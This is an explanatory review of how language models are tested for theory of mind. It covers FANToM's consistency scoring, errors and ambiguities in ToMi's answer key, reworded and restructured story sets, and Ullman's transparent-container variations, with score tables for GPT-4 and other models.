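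Kim and colleagues made the test this strict to detect what they call illusory theory of mind, in which a model answers one form of question correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. Suppose a model answers that Kailey does not know the breed, then lists her among the people who do. If both answers were based on a consistent representation of what Kailey knows, they should agree. The contradiction suggests that how the question was asked influenced at least the first answer.

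Each question also comes with two versions of the conversation. The short version contains only the part where the relevant person leaves and returns, and averages 13.8 turns, or about 300 words. The full version includes all the subtopics and averages 24.5 turns, so a model has to find the relevant passage first.

### The results in 2023

Kim and colleagues tested thirteen models, none of them a reasoning model. They compared the models with computer science graduate students, who answered only 32 question sets. The figures below are for short conversations. GPT-4 appears with two dates because the researchers ran the version OpenAI labelled as its June 2023 release in both June and October.

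| Score on short conversations (%) | Right belief chosen | Answerability list | Information-access list | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 (June) | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4 (June), chain of thought | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 (October), chain of thought | 74.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 | 14.8 |
| Davinci-003 | 17.7 | 56.3 | 33.8 | 0.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 30.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
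| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on FANToM | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

GPT-4 chose the right belief in nearly three quarters of cases but answered every question correctly in only about one set in eight. The researchers then added "let's think step by step" to the prompt to elicit a chain of thought. This more than doubled GPT-4's All score, but it was still about 60 points below the human score.

Kim and colleagues think it significant that models did so much worse on the lists than on the choice between beliefs. They regard the lists as prerequisites, because a model should have to know who is aware of a fact before it can say what someone believes about it. But the gap is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the lists are harder to get right. Guessing between two beliefs succeeds 50% of the time, while guessing at a list succeeds about 6% of the time, since four people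 can form sixteen lists (counting the empty one). And to say what Kailey believes, a model only has to know that Kailey missed the breed, even if it is wrong about Sally.

The researchers found better evidence of inconsistency by checking whether a model's answers to the answerability and information-access questions agreed on what each character knew. GPT-4's answers in June agreed for 66.8% of characters, and for 73.4% with a chain of thought. Some of the conflicts may have occurred because the model failed to find the relevant fact, which it has to do only for the answerability questions.

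Between June and October, GPT-4's All score with a chain of thought fell from 26.6% to 14.8% on the same test and under the same version name. This is a reason to treat the figures with caution. Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download, since a company can change a model that it offers only through its own service. They worry mainly that a company will train such a model on the test questions people send it, which would raise its scores, though in this case the score fell.

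### Davinci-003 and the pull of the full facts

Davinci-003 chose the right belief only 17.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so davinci-003 was not guessing. In the other cases, it credited the character with information that the character had missed. The relation network made the same mistake on ToMi, where it nearly always gave an object's real location when asked about a false belief.

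Poor reading does not explain this. A model has to connect the question with the right passage to choose the golden retriever so consistently, and davinci-003 did comparatively well on the factual questions. Kim and colleagues found that it gave better factual answers than two open models, Llama-2 Chat and Mistral Instruct, but worse free-response answers about beliefs. They infer that models tend to answer the belief question with the answer they would give to the factual one. The pattern does not hold for every model, since the June version of GPT-4 beat all three on both kinds of question, but it fits davinci-003 well.

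The result is hard to interpret because davinci-003's answerability lists named exactly the right people in 56.3% of sets, more than GPT-4's did even with a chain of thought. In many conversations, davinci-003 must have left the absent person off the list of those who knew the answer, then chosen the option in which that person believed the answer anyway. By the definition above, its correct lists are illusory theory of mind. But one could equally say that davinci-003 could often tell who had heard what, and that the tempting wording of the wrong belief overrode this when the two options were side by side. FANToM's scores are consistent with both readings.

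### What fine-tuning achieved

FANToM is not meant for training, but Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a small open model from Google, on part of it and tested the model on conversations about other topics. Its score on the choice between beliefs rose from 30.5% to 93.4%, about the same as the human score. Its All score rose from almost zero to 53.7%, twice GPT-4's best. The researchers concluded that even explicit training on the data does not easily produce coherent reasoning.

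The high belief score is weak evidence of belief tracking. When a question concerns missed information, the right option is always the one that reflects less knowledge, and the fine-tuned model could easily have learned to prefer that option. The All score is designed to guard against this.

However, the fine-tuned model's failures differed from GPT-4's. It got all the answerability questions right in 55.9% of sets and all the information-access questions right in 54.4%. Its All score was 53.7%, so when it got the access questions right, it almost always got everything else right too. GPT-4 with a chain of thought got all the answerability questions right in 40.2% of sets and all the access questions right in 57.7%, but everything right in only 26.6%, because it often got different question types right in different sets. The fine-tuned model mostly succeeded or failed on a whole conversation,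 as one would expect of a program that applies a single procedure to every question. That procedure could be tracking who was present or just looking for the words "I'm back".

### Patterns in the errors

When models got a list wrong, they more often included someone who was unaware of the information than left out someone who was aware. This shows the same tendency to answer from the full facts. With a chain of thought, models wrongly included people less often, but most of them wrongly left people out more often. On the yes-or-no questions, too, a chain of thought mainly reduced how often models described an unaware person as aware. It did not consistently reduce the opposite mistake.

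Kim and colleagues take this to mean that a chain of thought helps specifically with working out who is unaware. It could also make a model more reluctant to say that anyone knows anything. Worked examples had a similar effect on GPT-3 in ToMi, shifting its preference from one container to the other without teaching it which to choose. GPT-4's improvement was real, because it got many more lists right, and a correct list includes everyone who knows and no one who doesn't. For weaker models, reluctance seems the more likely explanation. With a chain of thought, Davinci-003's score on answerability lists fell from 56.3% to 49.4%, and the share of characters about whom Llama-2 Chat answered every question correctly fell from 27.1% to 15.2%.

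Models often did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, even though the extra layer of belief should make them harder. On free-response belief questions, ChatGPT got 21.2% of the first-order questions and 31.1% of the second-order ones right, while the June version of GPT-4 got 63.8% and 66.7%. With a chain of thought, ChatGPT did better on the first-order questions.

A second-order question need not be harder than a first-order one, as You and colleagues found for most of ToMi's second-order questions. Linda knows that Kailey missed the mention of the breed, so a question about what Linda thinks Kailey believes has the same answer as the first-order question about Kailey. That does not explain why the second-order scores are higher, though. Perhaps asking what Linda thinks Kailey believes makes it more obvious that Kailey's belief may differ from the facts.

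FANToM also divides second-order questions into two types. Some involve only two people, such as what Linda thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog. Others add a third person, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about Linda's dog. Several models did better on the two-person questions. Mistral Instruct got 35.5% of them right, compared with 25.1% of the three-person questions, while GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

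Full conversations lowered the scores further. GPT-4's All score in June fell from 12.3% to 4.5%, and from 26.6% to 15.4% with a chain of thought. The fine-tuned model's score fell less, from 53.7% to 47.1%. The tested person missed the same things in both versions, so the difference comes from having to find the relevant passage among the other subtopics and, probably, from other people joining and leaving.

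### Is the All score too strict?

Kim and colleagues concluded that theory of mind "has not yet emerged in any manner" in language models, and that the models rely mainly on correlations between words. In the summary for general readers, Kim repeated this conclusion but also claimed more narrowly that no existing model showed signs of a coherent theory of mind. The results support the narrower claim better. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 chose the right belief four times out of five, despite wording that made the wrong answer tempting. Without a chain of thought, it still answered every question about a given character correctly 53.2% of the time, which is far from reliable but hard to dismiss as no ability at all.

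The main objection to the broader claim is that lapses unrelated to belief also lower an all-or-nothing score. If someone has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all eleven answers in Kailey's set right is 0.95 to the eleventh power, or 57%. The human participants, who were students, did not have to answer the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers considered redundant after the lists, so their All score depends on three answers. At the same 95% reliability, the chance of getting all three right is 86%, close to the students' 87.5%. Real errors cluster, which reduces the effect, but the 87.5% and the 12.3% are still not fully comparable.

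In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that, of the tests they compared, FANToM showed the largest gap between reasoning models and the rest. They suggest this is because FANToM requires a model to answer every question of a type correctly, which accentuates the inconsistency of models that do not reason at length. On this account, part of what reasoning models gain is consistency rather than a new ability to think about beliefs.

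More generally, Hu and colleagues argue that a harder test usually places extra demands on the model, such as reading a longer text or keeping track of more people, and that a model can fail because of those demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) also argues that a model can fail a task despite having the underlying capacity, as developmental psychologists have long known to be true of children. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control conditions that test whether a model can handle the extra demands.

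FANToM's control task does this, and the results support the objection. Nobody in these conversations has missed the information, so a model has no difference in knowledge to track. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, had an All score of only 18.4%, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from the same year, scored 3.9%. Claude 3 Opus correctly listed the people who had access to the information in 96.9% of sets, but it did badly when asked yes-or-no questions about whether each person knew the correct answer to the factual question. Something about that form of question caused the errors, which cannot have come from the difficulty of imagining what an absent person missed.

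The objection does not explain the belief errors themselves. GPT-4 Turbo chose the right belief 87.6% of the time in the control conversations and 42.6% of the time when someone had missed the information. The format was identical, so it cannot explain the drop. The drop does not look like a general comprehension problem either. Chan and colleagues, who tested models on their translated questions in five languages, found that the models understood all the languages well but that their theory-of-mind scores varied by language. Many small lapses, only some of them about belief, could produce an All score of 12.3%, but they could not produce davinci-003's 17.7% on a choice between two options, because careless mistakes would only bring a model down towards 50%.

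## Ambiguous stories and doubtful answer keys

A model can also lose marks because the answer key is wrong, or because a story has more than one reasonable reading. Researchers have found both problems in ToMi, and at least one of FANToM's published examples has a doubtful key.

### Second-order questions with wrong answers

In *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) built a network for ToMi that saves a copy of its memory after every sentence and answers from the copy made when a character left. When they reviewed its mistakes, they noticed that the answer key was sometimes wrong. In one story, Liam leaves a bedroom where a pineapple is in a green cupboard, and Hunter then moves the pineapple to a blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will look for it. Liam missed the move, so the answer should be the cupboard, but the key gives the pantry.

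Arodi and Cheung found that ToMi's program failed to update its record of the characters' beliefs when a character leaves before the object is moved, or when a character who has left enters a different room. The answer key then gives the object's real location, and the program labels the question as true-belief. Both situations occur in the story of Carter, Abigail and the potato. The faulty program would presumably give the envelope instead of the suitcase as the answer to where Abigail thinks Carter will look.

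Sap and colleagues found the same errors in the stories they generated for GPT-3 and wrote that they did not know why the program produced them. They removed 824 of the 5,994 questions in their evaluation set, almost 14%. If all of these were second-order questions, about 41% of the second-order questions had wrong answers. The label counts suggest a lower figure, with about a quarter mislabeled. The 2019 scores imply that just over a quarter of the second-order questions were labeled as false-belief questions, compared with 52% in the 1,000 new stories that Arodi and Cheung generated after repairing the program.

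All these errors give the object's real location as the answer, so they penalise a model that tracks beliefs and reward one that just reports where the object is. They affect joint accuracy the most. A story has only two second-order questions, so 824 wrong answers in the key would affect at least 412 of the 999 stories, and a perfect belief tracker could get every question right in at most 59% of the set. EntNet's joint accuracy in 2019 was 66.8%, so if the 2019 stories had as many errors, EntNet must have learned some of them from its training stories, which came from the same program.

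When Arodi and Cheung trained EntNet on the repaired stories, it got 89% of second-order false-belief questions right, compared with 36.6% in 2019. The corrected labels probably don't account for the whole increase, because its score on first-order false-belief questions also rose, from 55% to 68%, and they reported no errors in those. Even at 89%, EntNet may not have been tracking beliefs well. It did better on false-belief than on true-belief questions at the second order, where false beliefs are now slightly more common. At the first order, where nearly four fifths of the questions involve true beliefs, it did better on the true-belief questions. A network that favoured whichever container was more often correct would show the same pattern.

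### A hat in a box and an apple in a pantry

ToMi's rooms, objects and containers are chosen at random, on the assumption that the choice doesn't affect the answers. Some combinations are odd. One story has a melon in a bathtub in a pantry, and in Liam's story the pantry is a container in a bedroom. The stories also never mention which room a container is in. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters to human readers.

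In their example, Oliver and Ethan enter the front yard, and Liam enters the kitchen. An object is in a basket. Ethan goes from the yard to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. The question is where Ethan thinks the object is, and the answer in the key is the basket. To reach that answer, a reader must infer that Oliver is still in the yard, that the basket must therefore be there too, and that Ethan saw it before he left.

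Sclar and colleagues gave 20 crowdworkers the story with either a hat moved to a box or an apple moved to a pantry. The answers agreed with the key 80% of the time for the hat, but only 20% of the time for the apple.

The likely reason is that pantries are usually in or near kitchens, and Ethan is in the kitchen. If Oliver put the apple in the pantry, he must have carried it into the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen him and would know where the apple is. ToMi's key depends on a rule that nobody changes rooms unless the story mentions it, which readers have no way of knowing. The people who answered "the pantry" may well have been thinking carefully about what Ethan could see, but a model that gives the same answer appears to have ignored Ethan's belief and reported the apple's real location.

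This was a small check of a single story, so it does not show how many ToMi stories have the problem. But even if only ten people saw each version, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. A fifth of the answers about the hat also disagreed with the key, although some of those may have come from careless workers.

Sclar and colleagues released a corrected ToMi, which also fixes the mislabelled second-order questions. After each sentence that places or moves the object, a program adds one that gives the container's location, such as "The basket is in the front yard". Readers no longer have to infer the location, so they can't assume that the pantry is in the kitchen. Arodi and Cheung had noticed the same ambiguity in a story about an eggplant, and pointed out that such stories test spatial reasoning and common sense as well as theory of mind.

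*OpenToM* (2024), a test that borrows some plots from ToMi, raises another objection. Someone who leaves a dining room may still be able to see into it if no wall separates it from the next room. This objection seems less serious, because it applies to every departure in every story, and most readers will assume that someone who leaves a room can no longer see into it.

### What a returning character knows

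Readers are much less likely to agree on what a character learns by returning to the room. In the doll experiment, Sally returns before the experimenter asks the question, but the right answer is still the basket because she cannot see into Anne's box. Grant and colleagues' milk stories follow the same rule. Nematzadeh and colleagues changed the rule for ToM-bAbI by treating all containers as transparent to anyone who enters the room. They could have added a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry" instead, but they worried that models would learn to give a fixed answer whenever that sentence appeared.

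Published descriptions of ToMi disagree about whether a character who returns after an object has been moved knows its new location. Arodi and Cheung write that the character does. Sclar and colleagues describe the containers as opaque and write that a character knows the new location only if they were in the room during the move.

The procedure that Le and colleagues published suggests that the containers are transparent. A third of the stories must be second-order false-belief stories, in which Sally knows the new location but Anne wrongly thinks she doesn't. The characters never speak, so Sally can only learn the new location by coming back after Anne has left. If the containers were opaque, she would learn nothing by returning, so no story would be of this type and the program would never finish.

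The scores of SymbolicToM, Sclar and colleagues' belief-tracking method, support this conclusion. Contrary to their description of ToMi, the method assumes that a character who enters a room learns everything about it. It could hardly have reached 98.6% with GPT-4o if the answer key followed the opposite rule.

*A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) includes a ToMi story in which this rule makes a sensible answer wrong. Benjamin and Isabella are in a workshop, and some pajamas are in a bottle. Benjamin leaves, Isabella moves the pajamas to a drawer and leaves too, and then Benjamin comes back. GPT-4 answered that Benjamin had missed the move and would still believe the pajamas were in the bottle. The researchers counted this as a failure, because according to the key he knows they are in the drawer. But most drawers have to be opened to see inside, and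 the story doesn't mention Benjamin opening this one. The same reasoning gives the correct answer about Sally in the doll experiment.

A third of ToMi's stories are second-order false-belief stories, and each has a first-order question about the character who returned. A reader who treats the containers as opaque will get that question wrong, so their joint accuracy cannot exceed about 67%, even if they make no other mistakes. These count as errors on true-belief questions, because under the answer key Benjamin knows where the pajamas are, and they may contribute to some reasoning models' low true-belief scores. Models can learn the rule from ToMi examples, and a small GPT-3 model that Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 of them got 98.5% of the questions right. A model given only a story and a question has to guess the rule, and the sentences about rooms added in the corrected ToMi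 do not help it.

### How carefully people checked FANToM

Three crowdworkers, from a group of 32 who had passed a test on judging coherence, read each FANToM conversation. One of the three readers judged the conversation incoherent in ten cases, and Kim and colleagues revised all ten. Workers also checked the answers to the belief questions, which led Kim and colleagues to remove about 8.6% of the question sets, but they do not specify how many workers checked each answer. Approving a proposed answer is also a weaker test than answering independently, because a checker may accept a plausible answer that they would not have given themselves.

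Researchers have examined other tests more thoroughly. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) collected answers from about 13 people for each of 600 items from BigToM, another theory-of-mind test. Average agreement ranged from 68% to 94%, depending on the type of question. The study excluded items with less than 90% agreement because they often had incoherent stories or debatable answers. *Jev-ToM* (2026) drew on nine theory-of-mind tests. Pairs of its three annotators, all experienced with such questions, gave the same answer only about 82% of the time. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of FANToM or a corrected version of it.

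The human baseline gives some indication of how sound the answer key is. Eleven students answered 32 question sets and matched the key completely on 28 of them, which is the 87.5% that Kim and colleagues report. With so few sets, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 95%. Because only one student answered each set, we can't tell whether a student who disagreed with the key made a mistake or found a doubtful item.

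### Gina and the upbeat songs

One example in the FANToM paper has an answer key that many readers would dispute. Gina is away when Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by reminding herself why she wanted to get fit. When Gina comes back, Sabrina tells her they were discussing their most challenging workouts. Sabrina then asks what makes a good workout playlist, and Anna mentions upbeat songs. According to the key, Gina now believes Anna motivated herself with the songs.

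The dialogue gives this some support. Gina replies that fast music can help during tough workouts, so she would probably mention the songs if pressed for an answer. But Anna was talking about playlists in general, not explaining how she had coped with a hard workout. Gina also knows that the others have just discussed their hardest workouts without her, so she could reasonably answer that she doesn't know how Anna motivated herself. Even if Gina would guess the songs, that doesn't mean she believes they motivated Anna.

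The problem comes from how Kim and colleagues produced the key. GPT-4 found something that fitted the factual question in the part of the conversation Gina had heard, and that became Gina's belief in the key. When GPT-4 found nothing relevant, as with Alec and Hazel's investments, the answer in the key is that the person does not know, which is easier to defend.

The doubt about Gina matters more for some question types than for others. The multiple-choice question offers only two beliefs, that Anna listened to songs or that she reminded herself of her goals. Gina could not have known about the goals, so a model that tracks what she heard should still choose the songs. The lists are also sound, because Sabrina and Anna heard the original answer and Gina did not.

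The free-response question is less reliable. If a model answers that Gina doesn't know, the scoring program can only check which of the two prepared answers is closer in meaning, and neither is close. A more detailed answer, that Gina doesn't know Anna reminded herself why she wanted to get fit, may be more likely to be marked wrong, because it repeats much of the wrong answer in order to deny it. Some of the drop in scores when free responses are included may therefore come from the scoring. GPT-4's best All score falls from 26.6% to 18.4%, and the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL's falls from 53.7% to 26.5%.

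### Which results survive

ToMi's flaws are unlikely to explain the 2019 networks' low scores on first-order false-belief questions. The known labelling errors are in second-order questions. The networks had learned only from generated stories, so they had no everyday knowledge of where pantries are, and their training examples followed the same rule about returning characters as the test. The memory network's 12.6% and the relation network's 10.4% are therefore still evidence that both networks mostly reported where the object actually was. Their second-order scores and joint accuracies are much less trustworthy.

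Sap and colleagues removed the mislabelled questions before testing GPT-3, but the unstated rooms and the rule about returning characters could still have lowered its scores. These flaws do not explain why GPT-3 chose the latest container more or less often depending on the number of examples, so the conclusion that it could not reliably choose the right container for a character still holds. GPT-4's score of 59% is harder to interpret because it was given no examples from which to learn ToMi's conventions. More recently, GPT-4o scored 77.0% on questions with corrected labels, but even that score may understate how well it tracked beliefs.

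*A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* reports that GPT-3.5-Instruct, an OpenAI model, could reproduce whole portions of both ToMi and FANToM word for word. If a model has memorised the answers too, faulty keys can raise its score, because it gets credit for repeating wrong answers.

On FANToM, doubtful items can lower the All score, but they cannot explain the gap between GPT-4 and the students. Even if the students' true rate of agreement with the key were only 72%, and every disagreement were due to a flaw in the key, GPT-4's best score would still be 45 points below that. Davinci-003's 17.7% on the choice between two beliefs is even harder to attribute to the key, because the students agreed with it on 30 of 32 such questions. The flaws matter more for models that score close to the students, because the baseline is so uncertain that a model at 80% and one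 at 90% could both be at human level.

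## Changing the stories to see whether the scores hold

Even with a perfect answer key, a model could score high on ToMi by relying on a pattern in the stories instead of working out what Sally believes from what she saw. Researchers can check for this by changing the stories in ways that leave that reasoning the same, such as using new wording or adding a third person to the room. The model should still answer correctly if it reasons this way, but fail if it relied on a pattern that the change removed.

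Changing a few words can also reverse the right answer. If Sally's basket and Anne's box are made of glass, Sally can see the marble in the box when she comes back, so she will look there. A model that tracks what Sally can see should change its answer, while a model that has only learned the usual plot should still answer "the basket".

Writing new stories is not enough if the plot stays the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 false-belief stories from scratch for *ToMBench*, so that models could not have seen them in training. GPT-4 still did better on them than the graduate students who served as the human baseline. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the stories' fixed template, in which one person typically moves something without another knowing. A model that has learned this plot can apply it to new names and objects.

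### Two rooms, three characters, four containers

Sclar and colleagues, who corrected ToMi's answer key, also built three test sets of 100 stories with new plots. They kept ToMi's actions and sentence forms, so a model that can read ToMi should have no trouble with the language.

The two-room set joins two false-belief stories about the same characters, say Ruth and Omar. Omar leaves a room, and Ruth moves a hat from a box to a crate. Both then enter another room, Ruth leaves, and Omar moves a different object. All the questions are second-order, such as where Ruth thinks Omar will look for the hat.

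In the set with three active characters, Ruth, Omar and Lily are in a room with a hat in a box. Omar leaves. Ruth moves the hat to a crate while Lily watches, then leaves too. Lily, now alone, moves the hat to a drawer. The questions are again second-order and cover every pair of characters. Ruth expects Omar to look in the box and Lily to look in the crate.

The four-container set goes back to two characters and one object. Ruth moves the hat from a box to a crate, Omar comes in, and Ruth leaves. Omar then moves the hat to a drawer and finally to a basket. This set has both first-order and second-order questions.

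The small GPT-3 model that Sclar and colleagues had fine-tuned on ToMi fell from 98.5% on ordinary ToMi stories to 51%, 68% and 32% on the new sets. Arodi and Cheung's network, also trained on ToMi, fell from 92.3% to 49%, 65% and 78%.

The fine-tuned model may have learned shortcuts from ToMi's plots. In ToMi the object moves only once, so the right answer is always either the first container or the last, and a model can learn to choose between them without following anything in between. But in the four-container set, three of the four right answers are the crate, which is neither the first container nor the last. Every ToMi story also moves just one object, so a model trained on ToMi never has to check which object a container held.

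The model's scores on two of the sets almost exactly match those of a program that always names the first container in the story. So do its scores on some third-order questions that Sclar and colleagues added to the three-character stories, such as where Ruth thinks Omar thinks she will look. The first column of the table follows from the plots, and the others give the measured scores.

| Correct answers (%) | Always naming the first container | GPT-3 fine-tuned on ToMi | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
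|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 50 | 51 | 58 | 1 |
| Three active characters | 67 | 68 | 62 | 0 |
| Three active characters, third-order questions | 75 | 76 | 26 | 8 |
| Four containers | 0 | 32 | 97 | 48 |

Three matches in a row make it likely that the model often named the first container by default, which is the right answer in ToMi whenever a character has missed the move. However, other patterns of answers could produce the same totals, and the model must have done something else in the four-container stories.

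GPT-4 had no special training on ToMi, and its scores don't clearly drop when the stories are changed. On ordinary ToMi stories, it got 64% of second-order false-belief questions right in a sample of 100. The two-room and three-character questions are also second-order false-belief questions, so its scores of 58% and 62% on them are about what one would expect. Its 97% on the four-container set is harder to explain. Half of those questions are second-order, so it must have got at least 94% of the second-order ones right, even though the object moves three times.

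Where GPT-3.5 scored near zero, Sclar and colleagues report that it declined to answer, for instance by replying that the text did not say where one character thinks another will look. Those scores are therefore not evidence that it misjudged the characters' beliefs. Its 48% on the four-container set is consistent with answering the first-order questions and declining the rest. It may also have refused the third-order questions more often than it reasoned badly about them.

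The effect on other untrained models varied. LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, got 77% of ToMi's second-order false-belief questions right but only 26% in the two-room stories and 36% in the three-character ones. Flan-T5-XL did better in the two-room stories, rising from 56% to 86%. If the new plots simply made the task harder, both models should have done worse.

### The same stories in other words

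Sclar and colleagues also kept ToMi's plots but reworded the sentences to make a test called ParaphrasedToMi. They had a GPT-3 model suggest rewordings of each sentence type and removed the incorrect ones by hand. This left 19 ways to say that someone exited a room, 18 to say that someone moved an object, and 38 to say where an object is. For example, a character may bolt from the porch or tiptoe out of it, and an envelope with a potato inside may be "safeguarding" the potato.

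Arodi and Cheung's network lost 54 points on average and did worse on every type of question. The fine-tuned GPT-3 model lost about 40 points on false-belief questions but still did well on the others. Models without special training also did considerably worse than on plain ToMi.

The fine-tuned model lost accuracy as one would expect if it often failed to recognise a departure described in unfamiliar words. If it does not register that Abigail "flew from the porch", it will treat her as having seen the potato move and answer with the potato's current location. That answer is wrong when the question is about a false belief, but right when it is about a true belief or where the potato really is. So the model may have had a narrow ability to track who was present, limited to stories that used the word "exited".

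Some of the paraphrases also change the meaning. One replaces "entered the kitchen" with "approached the kitchen", but a person can approach a kitchen without going in. Another replaces "moved" with "hid", which suggests that someone wants to keep the object's location secret. These changes could lead a careful reader to a different answer, so they may account for some of the losses.

Reinforcement learning has run into the same difficulty. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes small models trained on several theory-of-mind tests with rewards for correct answers. The models mastered those tests, but the skill did not generalise to others.

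### Glass boxes and transparent bags

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models, because GPT-3.5 solved most of his newly written false-belief stories. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took two of those stories and changed details that determine what a character can know.

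In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave this answer a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the story so that the bag was made of transparent plastic. Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

The other story follows the doll experiment. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves it to a box. When Ullman changed the containers to a glass chest and a transparent plastic box, GPT-3.5 still predicted that John would think the cat was where he had left it. It made the same mistake when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room, and when the cat sat on the containers instead of in them. It even gave the old location when asked where Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was.

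ToMi's answer key assumes that returning characters can see where an object is, although the stories never mention it. A model that overlooks what characters can see even when the story specifies glass will probably also get ToMi's questions about returning characters wrong.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine correctly multiplies a hundred pairs of small numbers but cannot multiply 213 by 261, nobody would credit it with 99% success at multiplication, because it has probably memorised the small products. This comparison is a good argument against the claim that a model has a general method, but a weaker argument that it has no relevant ability, since a person who has learned long multiplication can also slip on large numbers. Ullman acknowledged that the failures might reflect trouble understanding the scene, or words like "in" and "on",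 as well as trouble with beliefs.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) expanded Ullman's examples into a larger test by applying his changes to Kosinski's other stories. The figures below are for the 73 moved-object examples across all categories. Davinci-002 is an older GPT-3-family model.

| Version of the story | Davinci-002 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
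| Transparent containers | 66.7 | 0 |
| Object on the containers instead of in them | 71.4 | 0 |
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8 | 68.8 |

GPT-4 got 97.5% on Kosinski's original stories but did worse than its predecessor on these three altered versions. One would expect this if GPT-4 had learned the plot of the false-belief test more thoroughly. Because there were only two containers to choose from, a score of 0% means that it chose the old answer every time. However, GPT-4 did not ignore all new information, since it got 83.3% right when somebody told the absent character about the move.

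Shapira and colleagues suggest explanations other than a memorised plot. People seldom write down the obvious, so training text rarely includes stories in which someone comes home and sees the cat in plain view. Developers had also trained the newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant and so give too much weight to the label on a transparent bag.

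GPT-3.5 answered 70% of ToMi's questions correctly overall but only 46% of the false-belief questions. The researchers then turned the questions from 30 ToMi stories into sentences to complete, as in Kosinski's test. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories, but it completed every sentence correctly for only 20% of the ToMi stories. Errors in ToMi's answer key for second-order questions may have lowered the ToMi figure, which was 52% without those questions.

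Shapira and colleagues conclude from the gap that the models were matching patterns from the Sally and Anne story. Kosinski's set contained only false-belief stories, so a model that always applied the familiar plot would do well on it. ToMi also has stories in which the character sees the move. In one short story from the paper, Natalie leaves before Michal moves her ring from box A to box B, and ChatGPT correctly answers that Natalie will look in box A. In another, Natalie stays in the room, but ChatGPT gives the same answer and explains that she did not witness the move. The 2019 networks tended to make the opposite mistake of overlooking a character's absence.

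Still, the two sets are hard to compare directly because ToMi requires several correct answers about each story, includes irrelevant characters and doesn't state its rules about rooms and containers. Any of these could lower a model's score even if the model uses no shortcut.

### What a transparent bag implies

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which step the models were missing. They added one piece of information to a story the models had failed and checked whether the score recovered. They used stories like the one about Sam's bag. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

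They had 14 such stories and collected 20 answers to each version from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The main results were these:

| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 22 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19 | 20 |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |

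Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so its meaning was probably not the problem. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but both models still chose the wrong food most of the time. GPT-4's accuracy recovered only when the story also stated that she recognised the contents.

The extra sentence could have helped just by putting more text between the label and the question, or by mentioning a mental state. Pi and colleagues tested both possibilities with GPT-4. It scored 27% when the story said Anna recognised what the label said and 56% when it said she "visualized" what was inside, so neither possibility accounts for the rise to 90%.

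Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching surface patterns, because their altered stories were no closer to the classic test than Ullman's were. Once GPT-4 had the missing information, it could work out what Anna wanted. On this view, a model can represent a character's belief and still fail because it doesn't infer what the character has noticed.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, attribute many of the errors to limited knowledge of the world, since a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But the results don't fit this well, because telling the models that anyone could see inside had no effect. The models failed to infer that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is. Pi and colleagues accept that this inference is arguably part of theory of mind, and that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind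 should make it unaided. The sentence that raised GPT-4's score to 90% also comes close to supplying the answer, because it states that Anna knows about the ice cream.

Pi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by James Strachan and others in which human participants also did relatively badly on the version with a transparent container. This is another reason not to treat these stories as a simple test that any competent reader passes. People may assume that a story would not mention a misleading label unless it misled somebody.

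### Which failures persist

De Haan and colleagues repeated most of Ullman's changes in January 2026, with newly written stories in case the originals had entered the training data. They tested four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini) and tested Claude again with its reasoning switched off. They used two stories for each change and gave full marks only when both the answer and the explanation were correct.

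The reasoning models now solved most of the stories about misleading labels, including the one with a transparent container. They also got full marks when somebody told the absent character about the move. But they still failed when a moved object was in plain view. With transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the other reasoning models got zero. When the object was on the containers instead of in them, all the reasoning models got zero, as did Claude without reasoning.

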